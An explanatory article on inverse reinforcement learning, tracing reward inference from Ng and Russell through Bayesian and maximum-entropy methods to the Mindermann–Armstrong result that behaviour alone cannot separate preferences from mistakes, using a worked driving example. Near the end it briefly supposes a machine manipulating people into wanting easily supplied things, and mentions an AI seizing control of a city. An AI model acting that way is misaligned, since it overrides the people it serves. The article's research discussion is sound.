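# Inverse reinforcement learning beyond optimal experts and human-demonstrable behaviour

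## What does inverse reinforcement learning infer, and what does it assume?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone wants from what they do. What they want is represented by a reward function, which gives each state or action a number for how desirable it is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and an algorithm finds, mostly by trial and error, behaviour that earns a lot of reward. This works well for chess, where a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. For many other tasks, nobody knows how to write the reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) repeats two examples from earlier work on robots, cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A person can still demonstrate how to clean a table, and IRL tries to infer the reward function from the demonstration.

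Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). According to Arora and Doshi's *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), one application he had in mind was building computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand. Andrew Ng and Russell then gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which is to extract the reward function behind observed, optimal behaviour. Economists had been working on nearly the same question since the 1980s under the name of dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust find that the two fields ended up with much the same equations.

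Copying behaviour directly is one kind of imitation learning, the broader task of learning a policy from demonstrations, with or without a reward. Inferring a reward may have two advantages over direct copying. Arora and Doshi argue that a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, while the reward function still applies. Toussaint (2024), in a set of lecture slides titled *Inverse RL*, adds that a learner with the reward function can do better than the demonstrator. Both advantages depend on the inferred reward being correct, or close to it.

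### A drive to work in four states

IRL methods model the demonstrator's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities for the next state given the present state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

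A driver on the way to work, with γ = 0.8, chooses between two routes at a junction. Route A is the main road, where traffic may delay the car. Route B is a rough lane.

| State | Reward per step | What happens next | Occupancy, always A | Occupancy, always B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | −1 | A leads to the main road, B to the lane | 1 | 1 |
| Main road | −1 | Office with probability 0.75, otherwise another step in traffic | 1 | 0 |
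| Lane | −2.5 | Office | 0 | 0.8 |
| Office | 0 | The driver stays there | 3 | 3.2 |

A policy specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. Its value is the discounted sum of rewards that the driver can expect from following it. On the main road, the driver receives a reward of −1 now and is still there a step later with probability 0.25, so the value $V$ of being on the main road satisfies $V = -1 + 0.8 \times 0.25\,V$, which gives −1.25. This is a small case of the Bellman equation, which relates the value of each state to the values of the states that may follow. At the junction, route A therefore has value −1 + 0.8 × (−1.25) = −2, and route B has value −1 + 0.8 × (−2.5) = −3. The value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards is usually written $Q^*(s,a)$.

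The last two columns show the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair. The table lists only states because only the junction offers a choice of action. Multiplying each frequency by its reward and adding the results gives the policy's value again, which is −1 − 1 = −2 for route A. A policy's value depends on the policy only through these frequencies, so they appear often in IRL.

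### Deleting the reward column

In the inverse problem, the learner has to infer the rewards from the driver's behaviour. It knows the roads and the odds of traffic, and it sees the driver take route A every morning.

Ng and Russell began with the strictest assumption, that the demonstrator acts optimally, and characterised every reward function under which the observed policy is optimal. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, also lecture slides, derives their condition from the requirement that no departure from the policy may gain anything:

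$$(P_{\pi^*} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{\pi^*})^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Here $P_a$ holds the transition probabilities when the driver takes action $a$ everywhere, $P_{\pi^*}$ holds those under the observed policy, and the inverse matrix turns rewards into values. For the driver all of this boils down to one line:

$$1.25\,R_{\text{main}} - R_{\text{lane}} - 0.25\,R_{\text{office}} \ge 0.$$

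The true reward column satisfies the condition, as do a column that gives the lane a reward of minus one million and a column of zeros. The junction's own reward does not appear in the condition because the driver receives it whichever way they turn.

Ng and Russell identified this degeneracy as a key issue and addressed it with a heuristic. Among the reward functions that meet the conditions, they choose one that separates the observed policy as far as possible from other policies. The conditions are linear, so a linear programme finds such a function quickly. Parr lists two practical fixes: a cap on the rewards, without which the separation could grow indefinitely, and a penalty on their total size, which favours rewards of zero in most states.

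In the driver example, with a cap and no penalty, the programme sets the main road's reward to the cap and the rewards for both the lane and the office to the opposite limit. The driver appears to loathe the office only because the lane gets there slightly sooner on average. A moderate penalty brings the office's reward back to zero. Both answers come from the analyst's tie-breaking rule, not from the driver's behaviour.

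### Matching the demonstrator without knowing the reward

Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), showed how a learner can perform nearly as well as the demonstrator without resolving the ambiguity in the reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known state features, $R(s) = w^\top \phi(s)$, with unknown weights $w$. The value of a policy is then $w^\top \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$, the policy's feature expectations, is the expected discounted total of each feature that the policy collects. If the weight vector has length at most 1 and the learner's feature expectations lie within ε of the demonstrator's, the values of their policies differ by at most ε, whatever the weights are.

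The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first finds the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms all the policies produced so far by the widest margin. It then solves the ordinary reinforcement learning problem for those weights and adds the resulting policy to the set. It stops when the margin is small. Parr puts the number of rounds at roughly $k \log k$ for $k$ features. Abbeel and Ng guaranteed performance close to the demonstrator's, but acknowledged that the procedure may never recover the demonstrator's reward.

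A learner whose performance is close to the demonstrator's also inherits the demonstrator's mistakes. Suppose the driver takes route A on 80% of mornings and the lane on the other 20%. The feature expectations are then 0.8 for the main road and 0.16 for the lane, and a learner that matches them must also take the lane one morning in five. It earns −2.2, when it could have earned −2. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) also pointed out that the learner needs a mixture of policies to match flawed demonstrations, that many different mixtures will match them, and that Abbeel and Ng offered no way to choose among them.

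The assumption of exact optimality fits this driver even less well. If both routes are optimal, they must have equal value, so the learner has to conclude that the driver is indifferent between them, ignoring the clear preference for one route in the data.

### Allowing for noise

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), replaced the optimal demonstrator with one who usually chooses well. Their demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, which means that the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

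$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}.$$

The rationality constant β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the model approaches exact optimality. Between these extremes, the person is less likely to make a mistake the more reward it loses.

The learner starts with a prior probability for each reward function and updates it by Bayes' rule as it observes actions. Suppose it considers two reward functions that are equally likely at first. Under the first, route A is better than route B by 1, and under the second it is worse by 1. With β = 1, each morning on route A multiplies the odds in favour of the first by $e$, about 2.72, and each morning on route B divides them by $e$. After eight mornings on route A and two on route B, the odds are $e^6$, or about 403 to 1. If the learner assumed exact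 optimality, a single morning on route B would have ruled out the first reward function.

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning outputs a probability distribution over reward functions, so it represents the ambiguity among them instead of using a heuristic to choose one. This takes a lot of computation because every candidate reward function needs its own $Q^*$. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper that seeks to reduce this computation, notes that the basic method may have to solve that planning problem thousands of times.

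Ziebart and colleagues came to an exponential rule from another direction. They kept Abbeel and Ng's demand that the learner match the demonstrated features, and among all the distributions over paths that do so they chose the one with maximum entropy, the one that commits to no preference beyond what the matching requires. In an environment without chance, that distribution is

$$P(\xi \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top f_\xi}}{Z(\theta)},$$

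where $f_\xi$ counts the features along the path ξ, θ holds the reward weights, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the Boltzmann rule again, applied to whole trajectories, with β absorbed into the weights. Where chance plays a part they multiply in the transition probabilities, an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on how people behave.

The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the weights is the demonstrated feature counts minus the counts expected under the current weights. If the demonstrator spends more time on motorways than the model predicts, fitting raises the weight on motorways. At the optimum the two sets of counts match, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies. A backward and a forward pass through the states give the expected counts without enumerating the paths, whose number grows exponentially with their length.

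A model that applies the exponential to actions would infer different rewards from the same behaviour than a model that applies it to whole paths. Ziebart and colleagues drew three equally good routes between two points, two of which share their first stretch. Applying the exponential to paths gives each route a probability of one third. Applying it to actions splits the probability at each fork, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each.

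They tested the path model on GPS data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. They modelled the road network with over 300,000 states, 900,000 actions and 22 road features. On 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.79% of its distance with the route the driver took. The best action-based variant reached 77.74%, a maximum-margin method 75.29%, and predicting the fastest route, which uses no learned preferences, 72.38%. The path model therefore beat the next-best method by about one percentage point and the fastest-route prediction by about six. The differences are statistically significant, but they measure how well the model predicts routes, and a wrong reward function can also predict routes well.

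### Two options, and a number nobody observes

Many later methods ask people to compare two pieces of behaviour instead of producing one. The standard model for such answers is the Bradley–Terry formula. Toussaint gives it for two trajectories with β set to 1; with β written out it is

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi_1)}}{e^{\beta R(\xi_1)} + e^{\beta R(\xi_2)}},$$

with $R(\xi)$ for the total reward along a trajectory. This is the Boltzmann rule with two options on the menu. Divide the probability of the first option by that of the second and take the logarithm, and all that remains is β times the difference in reward.

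For the driver who takes route A 80% of the time, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so β times the difference is ln 4, about 1.39. An analyst who assumes β = 1 concludes that route A is better by 1.39, while one who assumes β = 2 gets 0.69. In the table above, the true difference was 1, so the driver's β is 1.39. The analyst could not learn this by observing more of the driver's choices, because they determine only the product of β, which measures how carefully the driver chooses, and the difference, which measures how strongly the driver cares.

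Economists interpret the formula differently. In the models that Rawat and Rust describe, people never make mistakes. On the 20% of mornings when the driver takes the lane, something the analyst cannot see made it the better choice. If those hidden influences follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), the choice probabilities have exactly the Boltzmann form, with β equal to one over the spread of the influences. The same equation therefore describes both a person who errs at random and a person who never errs. Both interpretations fit the data equally well, but the difference matters to someone deciding whether to help the driver avoid the lane.

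All these methods also assume that the demonstrator is only trying to do the task. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this "demonstration by expert" and count both the Bayesian and the maximum entropy models as noisy variants of it. In their counterexample, someone teaching a robot to make coffee shows it where the spare coffee is, which helps the robot learn but is an inefficient way to make a cup. They proved that acting optimally in isolation is generally not the best way to teach a learner that runs IRL, so good teachers deliberately break the assumption.

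### What a perfect demonstrator leaves open

Even if the driver is optimal and the learner has unlimited data on the driver's behaviour in every state, several reward functions remain possible. The literature calls this partial identifiability.

A reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the driver's. Adding a constant $c$ to a reward function changes every policy's value by $c/(1-\gamma)$, which is $5c$ here, and does not change their ranking. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also preserves the ranking. Under the Boltzmann model, a driver with no preferences would split evenly between the routes, so an 80/20 split rules out a constant reward. The model still leaves the scale of the rewards undetermined, because a change in scale can be offset by a change in β.

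Potential shaping is less obvious and does more damage. Pick any function Φ that gives each state a number, its "potential", and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for every move from $s$ to $s'$. Along a path the additions cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Only the starting state's term is left, and the driver cannot change where they start, so every policy loses the same amount and the optimal policy stays optimal. Noisy choices don't distinguish the original reward from the shaped one either, because shaping lowers the value of every action in a state equally and the Boltzmann probabilities depend only on differences between those values.

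If the lane has a potential of 5 and every other state has a potential of 0, turning into the lane earns −1 + 0.8 × 5 = 3 instead of −1, and driving along it earns −7.5 instead of −2.5. The whole route is still worth 3 − 0.8 × 7.5 = −3. Someone reading the new reward function would conclude that the driver loves turning into the lane and hates driving along it, and no behaviour on these roads could show that this is wrong.

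Shaped rewards can lead to different behaviour when the roads change. Suppose roadworks close the lane, so that a car turning into it ends up back at the junction. Under the true rewards, turning in repeatedly is worth −1/(1 − 0.8) = −5, so it is better to take the main road, which is worth −2. But a learner that has stored the shaped rewards as one number per state and action gets 3 each time it turns in, for a discounted total of 15, so it keeps turning in and never gets to work. Arora and Doshi's case for IRL was that rewards remain valid when the environment changes. This is true of the true reward, but may not be true of one that only explains the old behaviour.

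### Three open problems

This kind of ambiguity arises even with a flawless demonstrator, and people also make mistakes. The Boltzmann model allows for errors that scatter around the right answer. But a driver with an out-of-date map who takes the lane every morning, believing it is quicker, makes the same error each time, and every method above would attribute it to a preference for lanes. When the learner does not know which mistakes a person makes, it can explain the same behaviour as a mistake or as a preference, and how far behaviour can ever distinguish the two is an open question.

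A different problem arises when nobody can do the task well enough to demonstrate it. Feature matching is designed to reproduce the demonstrator's level of performance. To exceed that level, the learner needs a reward function that is still correct for behaviour no person has shown, or information from a source other than demonstrations.

Scale is another problem. The driver's world has four states, and Ziebart and colleagues chose 22 features by hand. The largest published real-world application that Rawat and Rust know of is a Google Maps model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, and it too models route choice on a known map. A network that writes prose or computer code has no such map to plan over and no agreed list of features, so the reward function has to be a neural network as well, and the exact planning that these early methods rely on is infeasible.

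## Can behaviour alone separate what people want from the mistakes they make?

Behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from their mistakes. Any record of what a person does, however complete, is consistent with every possible reward function if the learner can assume any pattern of mistakes. To narrow down what the person wants, the learner needs an assumption about how people choose. Researchers disagree about how much it has to assume and whether anyone can write the assumption down.

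### The easy goal inference problem

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, a post on the website Arbital, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano isolated the difficulty by removing the practical obstacles. The learner gets unlimited computation and the complete human policy, a lookup table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. For the driver on the way to work, the table covers every morning in every kind of traffic, and also what the driver would do after seeing a new map or hearing a lecture against lanes. The learner has to find any reasonable representation of roughly what the person wants. This version counts as easy because a real learner has far less to work with. Christiano still considered it wide open, even for a person making simple decisions in a toy universe.

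Christiano starts from the usual standard in machine learning, that a more accurate model is a better one. By this standard, the best model of human behaviour predicts exactly what the person would do, mistakes included. A machine that acts on the prediction takes the lane whenever the driver would have. To do better than the driver, it must sometimes depart from the prediction, and it needs information about which parts of the driver's behaviour to keep and which to discard. Only a model of the driver's errors contains that information, so Christiano calls the error model "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

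This error model cannot be learned by predicting behaviour, because two models that divide the same behaviour differently into wants and errors make identical predictions, and no amount of data can distinguish them. Christiano also doubted that anyone could write the model by hand. Evolution shaped the many interacting processes behind human decisions for reproduction, and he expected that describing how those decisions depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be about as hard as describing human behaviour in full.

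He still thought inferring goals from behaviour was a promising general approach. It can work for driving from one point to another, where people are nearly rational and a simple error model is roughly right. He thought it would probably fail for designing a city or running a company.

### Three ways to do better than a demonstrator

A learner can outperform a person by removing random noise, by pursuing the same reward with more skill, or by correcting systematic errors. Christiano's argument is a stronger objection to some of these than to others.

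Removing noise is affected least. If the driver takes the lane only on occasional mornings, a learner that always takes the main road does better, but it has to assume that the rarer choice is the mistake. This assumption is modest, though it conflicts with the economists' reading, on which the driver had a good reason to take the lane each time.

When the reward is known from a source other than human behaviour, more skill or computation is enough to outperform people. The rules of Go define winning, so a program can surpass every human player without a theory of human mistakes. A learner that has to infer the goal from people's play does need such a theory. In *Human Compatible*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about his 2019 book, Stuart Russell gives the example of Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo. Lee made losing moves because he could not calculate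 the winning ones. An observer who assumed that he was perfectly rational would have to conclude that he wanted to lose.

The argument matters most when the learner is meant to correct systematic errors. The driver with the out-of-date map takes the lane every morning, which is worth −3, when a route worth −2 is available. The data contain no better choices to imitate, and extra skill doesn't help if the learner has inferred that the driver likes lanes. The learner can do better than the driver only if it treats the lane as a mistake.

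### A person with two buttons

Christiano's argument is informal. Mindermann and Armstrong gave the problem a mathematical form in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (NeurIPS 2018). They describe a person as a pair: a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which takes any reward function and outputs a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and limitations. A pair is compatible with the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Like Christiano, they assume the learner knows the policy perfectly, so more observation would not help.

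The smallest example has one state and two buttons, a and b. The person always presses a.

| Planner | Reward for a | Reward for b | What a helper should press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | a |
| Anti-rational: picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | b |
| Indifferent: presses a whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Either |

All three pairs always predict the same presses, but they imply different ways to help the person. Seeing the person smile after pressing a doesn't show which pair is right, because the smile is also behaviour, and a planner that gets everything backwards would produce smiles at bad outcomes.

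The same ambiguity appears in more realistic cases than the anti-rational person. Someone who eats a doughnut every evening may care more about doughnuts than about health, or may care more about health and give in to temptation. A helper would buy the doughnuts if they accepted the first explanation and hide them if they accepted the second.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The central theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward and always output the policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function, though it does rule out planners that could never produce the observed policy.

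This ambiguity is worse than the kinds that arise with a perfect demonstrator. Adding a constant to the reward or changing its scale is harmless. Mindermann and Armstrong cite earlier work showing that a learner could resolve much of the remaining ambiguity by observing an optimal demonstrator under all possible transition dynamics. In the driver's case, closing the lane would expose the shaped reward function that made turning into it look attractive. When the demonstrator's rationality is unknown, new environments may not help, because the learner can always attribute the new behaviour to the planner.

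How much could this ignorance cost? The regret of a policy under a reward function is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for that reward function. Mindermann and Armstrong take over a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for corrupted reward signals:

$$\max_{R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)\ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}\ \max_{\pi',\,R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

Whatever policy the machine follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst regret possible. The proof uses the reward function with the widest range of value between the best and worst policies, together with its negative. The machine's policy loses at least half of that range under the original function if its value falls in the lower half, and under the negative if it falls in the upper half. Every reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour, so observing the person cannot rule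 out either of these two.

With two buttons and rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2. A helper who always presses *a*, as the person does, risks that much regret because the person might be anti-rational. A helper who tosses a coin risks an expected regret of only 1, so tossing a coin is safer in the worst case than copying the person.

That conclusion depends as much on worst-case reasoning as on people. Suppose the helper thinks it 99% likely that the person is rational and 1% likely that they are anti-rational, with rewards at the extremes. Pressing a then has an expected regret of 0.02, compared with 1 for the coin. The theorem allows such odds but shows that they cannot come from the person's behaviour.

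### Why simplicity does not supply the odds

Occam's razor, a preference for simple explanations, is the usual way around a no-free-lunch theorem. Mindermann and Armstrong's more surprising result is that it may not rule out even a hypothesis that sounds as contrived as an anti-rational chess champion.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Take the simplest planner-reward pair that fits the behaviour, whatever it happens to be. Applying its planner to its reward function produces the policy, so a program for the policy need be only slightly longer than a program for the pair. A few more lines of code then turn the policy into any of three degenerate pairs, which are the rows of the table generalised to any behaviour:

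- The indifferent planner outputs the policy, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- A greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.
- The greedy planner and its reward function both have their signs reversed.

If these conversions add at most $c$ bits, each degenerate pair is within $c$ bits of the simplest explanation. Reversing the sign of both halves of any pair also adds at most $c$ bits, so a person's true reward function and its opposite are about equally simple.

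*Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018), a longer version of the paper, tries other definitions of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not rule out the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy. Penalising only complex rewards, or only complex planners, fails because each degenerate pair has all its complexity in either the planner or the reward. Requiring the two to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not a pair whose planner is indifferent in some states and greedy in others.

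### How strong is the simplicity result?

Program length depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the true planner and reward function, and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions above are short, and admit that defining a reasonable language in general is an open problem. Still, the choice of language seems unlikely to help anyone find the true pair, because they would need to know that pair already to choose a language that gives it the shortest program.

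A more serious weakness is that two pairs can be "about equally simple" and still differ greatly in probability. The standard simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit. If reversing both signs adds ten bits, the original pair is 1,024 times as probable as the reversed one, which most people would consider decisive. The result limits the difference in length but doesn't establish which pair is shorter. Simplicity is therefore not guaranteed to favour the true reward function over its opposite, though it may often do so.

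Occam's razor misleads the learner only if the sensible explanation is also longer than the degenerate ones. Mindermann and Armstrong only conjecture this, and they support it with informal arguments. A sensible planner must specify how large each bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no real judgements about bias. These judgements also vary between people, since Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people's reports of their own values shift with the order of the questions. A pair that specifies all of this seems to need information that the policy lacks.

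These arguments show that the sensible pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the policy, which also contains every quirk about chocolate and wine. If the brain does run something like a planner on something like a reward function, the shortest program for a person's behaviour may do the same. Each degenerate pair would then be slightly longer, because it has to contain a program for that behaviour. Similarly, in physics, anyone can construct absurd combinations of laws and initial conditions that reproduce a complete record of events, yet scientists still trust simplicity.

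This objection seems right about the conjecture, though it does not affect the no-free-lunch theorem. But it works only if the brain divides neatly in two. If the shortest program for human behaviour has many interacting parts, as Christiano's description of the brain suggests, its length does not settle which parts are wants and which are defects. Someone still has to decide that, whereas physicists who can predict everything have no comparable decision to make.

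### What counts as a normative assumption?

Separating what people want from the mistakes they make requires what Mindermann and Armstrong call a normative assumption. This is a belief about which reward functions are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, and it cannot be learned from observation. They compare their theorem to David Hume's point that statements about what ought to be do not follow from statements about what is.

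Every method in the previous section relies on such an assumption. The Boltzmann model assumes that mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. Limiting the candidate planners to a short list is also an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss an earlier experiment that inferred which restaurants simulated agents preferred from their movements around a grid. They find its success unsurprising because it included only six planners, none of them anti-rational. They don't intend this as a criticism, since some assumption is unavoidable.

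Some of these assumptions are much easier to accept than others. The assumption that people are not systematically anti-rational is hardly controversial, and it rules out the second row of the table. Assuming that people want something rules out the third. But neither assumption settles whether the evening doughnut is a lapse, and one that did would amount to a view about how that person should live. Most of the practical difficulty comes from assumptions of this more contentious kind.

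Evidence from inside the person's head might replace some of them. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which only one unlikely pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat, and she stays in. She may want the money and believe she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win big, and believe from his confident play that he holds the unlikely pair. Her action is the same in both cases. They write a short program for each Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if it is above a half; the other estimates it from Bob's manner and stays in if it is below a half. Anyone who can read the program can tell which Alice is playing, as long as the variable called "cards" tracks the cards. Labels in a program are usually accurate, but a brain has none, so anyone reading it would first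 have to work out what each signal represents.

People infer each other's goals every day, seemingly without trouble, and often agree about who is making a mistake, although the theorem applies to them as much as to machines. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. This answers the most pessimistic reading of the theorem, because it means that people already have a workable set of assumptions. It doesn't show that the assumptions are correct. Agreement between two people who share a prior is weak evidence for that prior. When someone confirms "yes, that is what I wanted", the confirmation is more behaviour, which the listener interprets under the same assumptions. People also find it much easier to use these assumptions than to state them in code.

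A machine could instead learn to predict how people judge one another's motives, perhaps from what they write. This would give it people's shared assumptions in a usable form, along with their blind spots and the disagreements between cultures. Its designers would also be making a normative assumption by trusting these judgements. Armstrong's later research agenda divides the work similarly. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes a plan in which people build the right assumptions and definitions into the system, and the AI does most of the inferring.

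### Weaker demands on the learner

Some replies to Christiano try to avoid a full model of human error. One treats people as rational within the limits of their computing power. A person might accept £1,000 when offered it, but name the wrong digit when winning £1,000 depends on knowing the thousandth digit of π. A learner that assumed unlimited ability would infer that the person sometimes dislikes money. Allowing for limited computation would let the learner infer from the easy choice that the person wants money, attribute the wrong digit to the difficulty of the question, and interpret Lee Sedol's behaviour correctly too.

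People's mistakes often don't resemble those of an efficient algorithm that has run out of time. Mindermann and Armstrong judge it extremely difficult to explain these mistakes as shortcuts that were efficient in the environment where humans evolved. Such an explanation also assumes that human goals are roughly evolution's goals, which they say is certainly false.

Another reply is to replace the hidden reward function with a procedure. People get more information about the consequences of their choices and more time to think, and the machine extrapolates to what they would choose with unlimited amounts of both. Given a new map, the driver with the old one would take the main road. The lookup table helps here because it already lists what the driver does after seeing the new map.

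It also includes what the driver does after a month of propaganda from the lane-owners' association. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a manipulated person's behaviour fits more than one planner-reward pair. One pair describes a person rationally pursuing a new reward, and another describes a person who still has the old reward but whose behaviour the machine has overridden. A machine that gives even a small probability to the new reward may gain by manipulating people into wanting things that are easy to provide. The procedure therefore needs a rule for which experiences count as learning and which as manipulation. That rule is another normative assumption, but people could perhaps agree on it more easily than on a complete theory of error, since hardly anyone would object to the driver being shown a correct map.

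The least ambitious reply is to give up on inferring most of what people want. A machine can infer that someone doesn't want it to seize control of a new city without inferring whether they would prefer the city to have canals or trams. Perhaps a short description of a few human limitations would be enough to stop people from approving a catastrophe by accident. This approach requires less than the others because it relies on judgements that people share and express consistently. However, the machine learns little about how to improve on people in ordinary matters, so the easy goal inference problem stays unsolved.

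### Russell's minimal rationality

Russell has the most reason to resist the theorem, because his proposal for safe AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* relies on machines that are initially uncertain about human preferences, with human behaviour as the "ultimate source of information" about those preferences.

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Russell accepts that people are not perfectly rational but denies that recovering their preferences from behaviour is fundamentally impossible. It is logically possible, he says, that the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov wanted to lose every game but was so irrational that he kept playing the best moves, and that his delight at winning was a failed attempt to look unhappy. Russell traces this idea to the philosopher Donald Davidson's work on radical interpretation, and replies that it makes the word "preference"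 meaningless. If a player resigns every time he could give checkmate in one obvious move, it makes no sense to say that he wants to win.

Russell proposes to start from obvious choices and work backwards to harder ones. He assumes that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one, which he calls minimal rationality. If a person takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal, the learner may conclude that they prefer the money.

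This is a normative assumption in Mindermann and Armstrong's sense, and Russell says that he and Armstrong don't radically disagree. He thinks the assumption is modest and helps a great deal. For errors of knowledge or calculation, he is probably right. If a sign at the junction showed the true journey times, the driver's choice would be obvious and informative. The assumption helps less with weakness of will, which Russell also lists among human failings. Deciding whether to eat a doughnut requires no calculation, so a learner that trusts obvious choices will conclude that a person who eats it wants it. The learner needs a specific model of temptation to interpret that choice as a lapse, whether a researcher writes the model or a machine learns it from data under further assumptions.

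Russell thinks people depart from rationality most by choosing within a nest of earlier commitments and considering only a few options at a time. For example, he was answering an interviewer's questions because he had agreed to the interview, and he had agreed to it because he had written a book. An observer who ignored these commitments might wonder why he was not trading stocks on his phone, and draw the wrong conclusion about his interest in money.

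All these positions assume that the person has something like a reward function for the learner to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes this, arguing that preferences leave out much of the meaning of human values, that some values may have no common scale, and that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility. If so, even a learner with a perfect model of human error would find no single reward function. Christiano had allowed for something similar. He thought progress in cognitive science was more likely to show that his question was badly defined than to answer it.

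## Can human mistakes be modelled, or learned from data?

A researcher who knows how a person errs can build those errors into the planner and then infer the reward by the usual Bayesian method. This works well in simulations, sometimes better than learning from a person who makes no errors. Learning the errors from data is harder. Attempts so far have needed extra assumptions, and Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem implies that such assumptions are unavoidable. Most of the evidence comes from simulated people, because researchers don't know a real person's true reward function and so can't check the inferred one against it.

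### A preference that reverses

Suppose someone can have 6 units of reward on Friday or 10 units on Saturday. The standard model multiplies a reward by γ for each day of delay. People often behave more like hyperbolic discounters, who in the simplest version divide a reward by 1 plus the delay in days.

| Day of decision | 6 units on Friday | 10 units on Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 6/5 = 1.2 | 10/6 = 1.67 |
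| Friday | 6/1 = 6 | 10/2 = 5 |

On Monday the person plans to wait for Saturday's 10 units, but on Friday they take the 6 units, even though their reward function hasn't changed. Standard discounting cannot produce this reversal, because it makes Saturday's reward worth 10γ/6 times as much as Friday's no matter which day the person decides.

A Boltzmann learner with γ = 0.8 and β = 1 infers the wrong reward function from the final choice. Suppose it starts with two equally likely reward functions, one in which Saturday's reward is worth 10 and one in which it is worth 5. After a day's discounting these come to 8 and 4, compared with 6 for Friday's reward. Each time the person takes Friday's reward, the odds in favour of the second reward function rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4. After three such Fridays the odds are 403 to 1 that Saturday's reward is worth only 5. Treating each Monday's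 plan as a choice too lowers the odds to about 35 to 1, but more data of the same kind would still strengthen the wrong conclusion.

When the learner instead models the discounting correctly, Friday's choice is 1.33 times as likely if Saturday's reward is worth 5 rather than 10, but Monday's plan is 1.5 times as likely if the reward is worth 10 rather than 5. Together, the choice and the plan slightly favour the true value, 10.

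Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built this kind of model in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They treat the reward function $R$, the person's beliefs $b$ and the steepness of discounting $k$ as unknowns and infer all three together:

$$P(R, b, k \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid R, b, k)\, P(R, b, k).$$

To compute the likelihood of the observed behaviour, the learner simulates a person who plans with a given set of beliefs and a given form of discounting, then chooses with Boltzmann noise. For example, someone who walks to a closed noodle shop may like noodles and wrongly believe the shop is open. A learner that assumed the person had full knowledge would have trouble explaining the walk.

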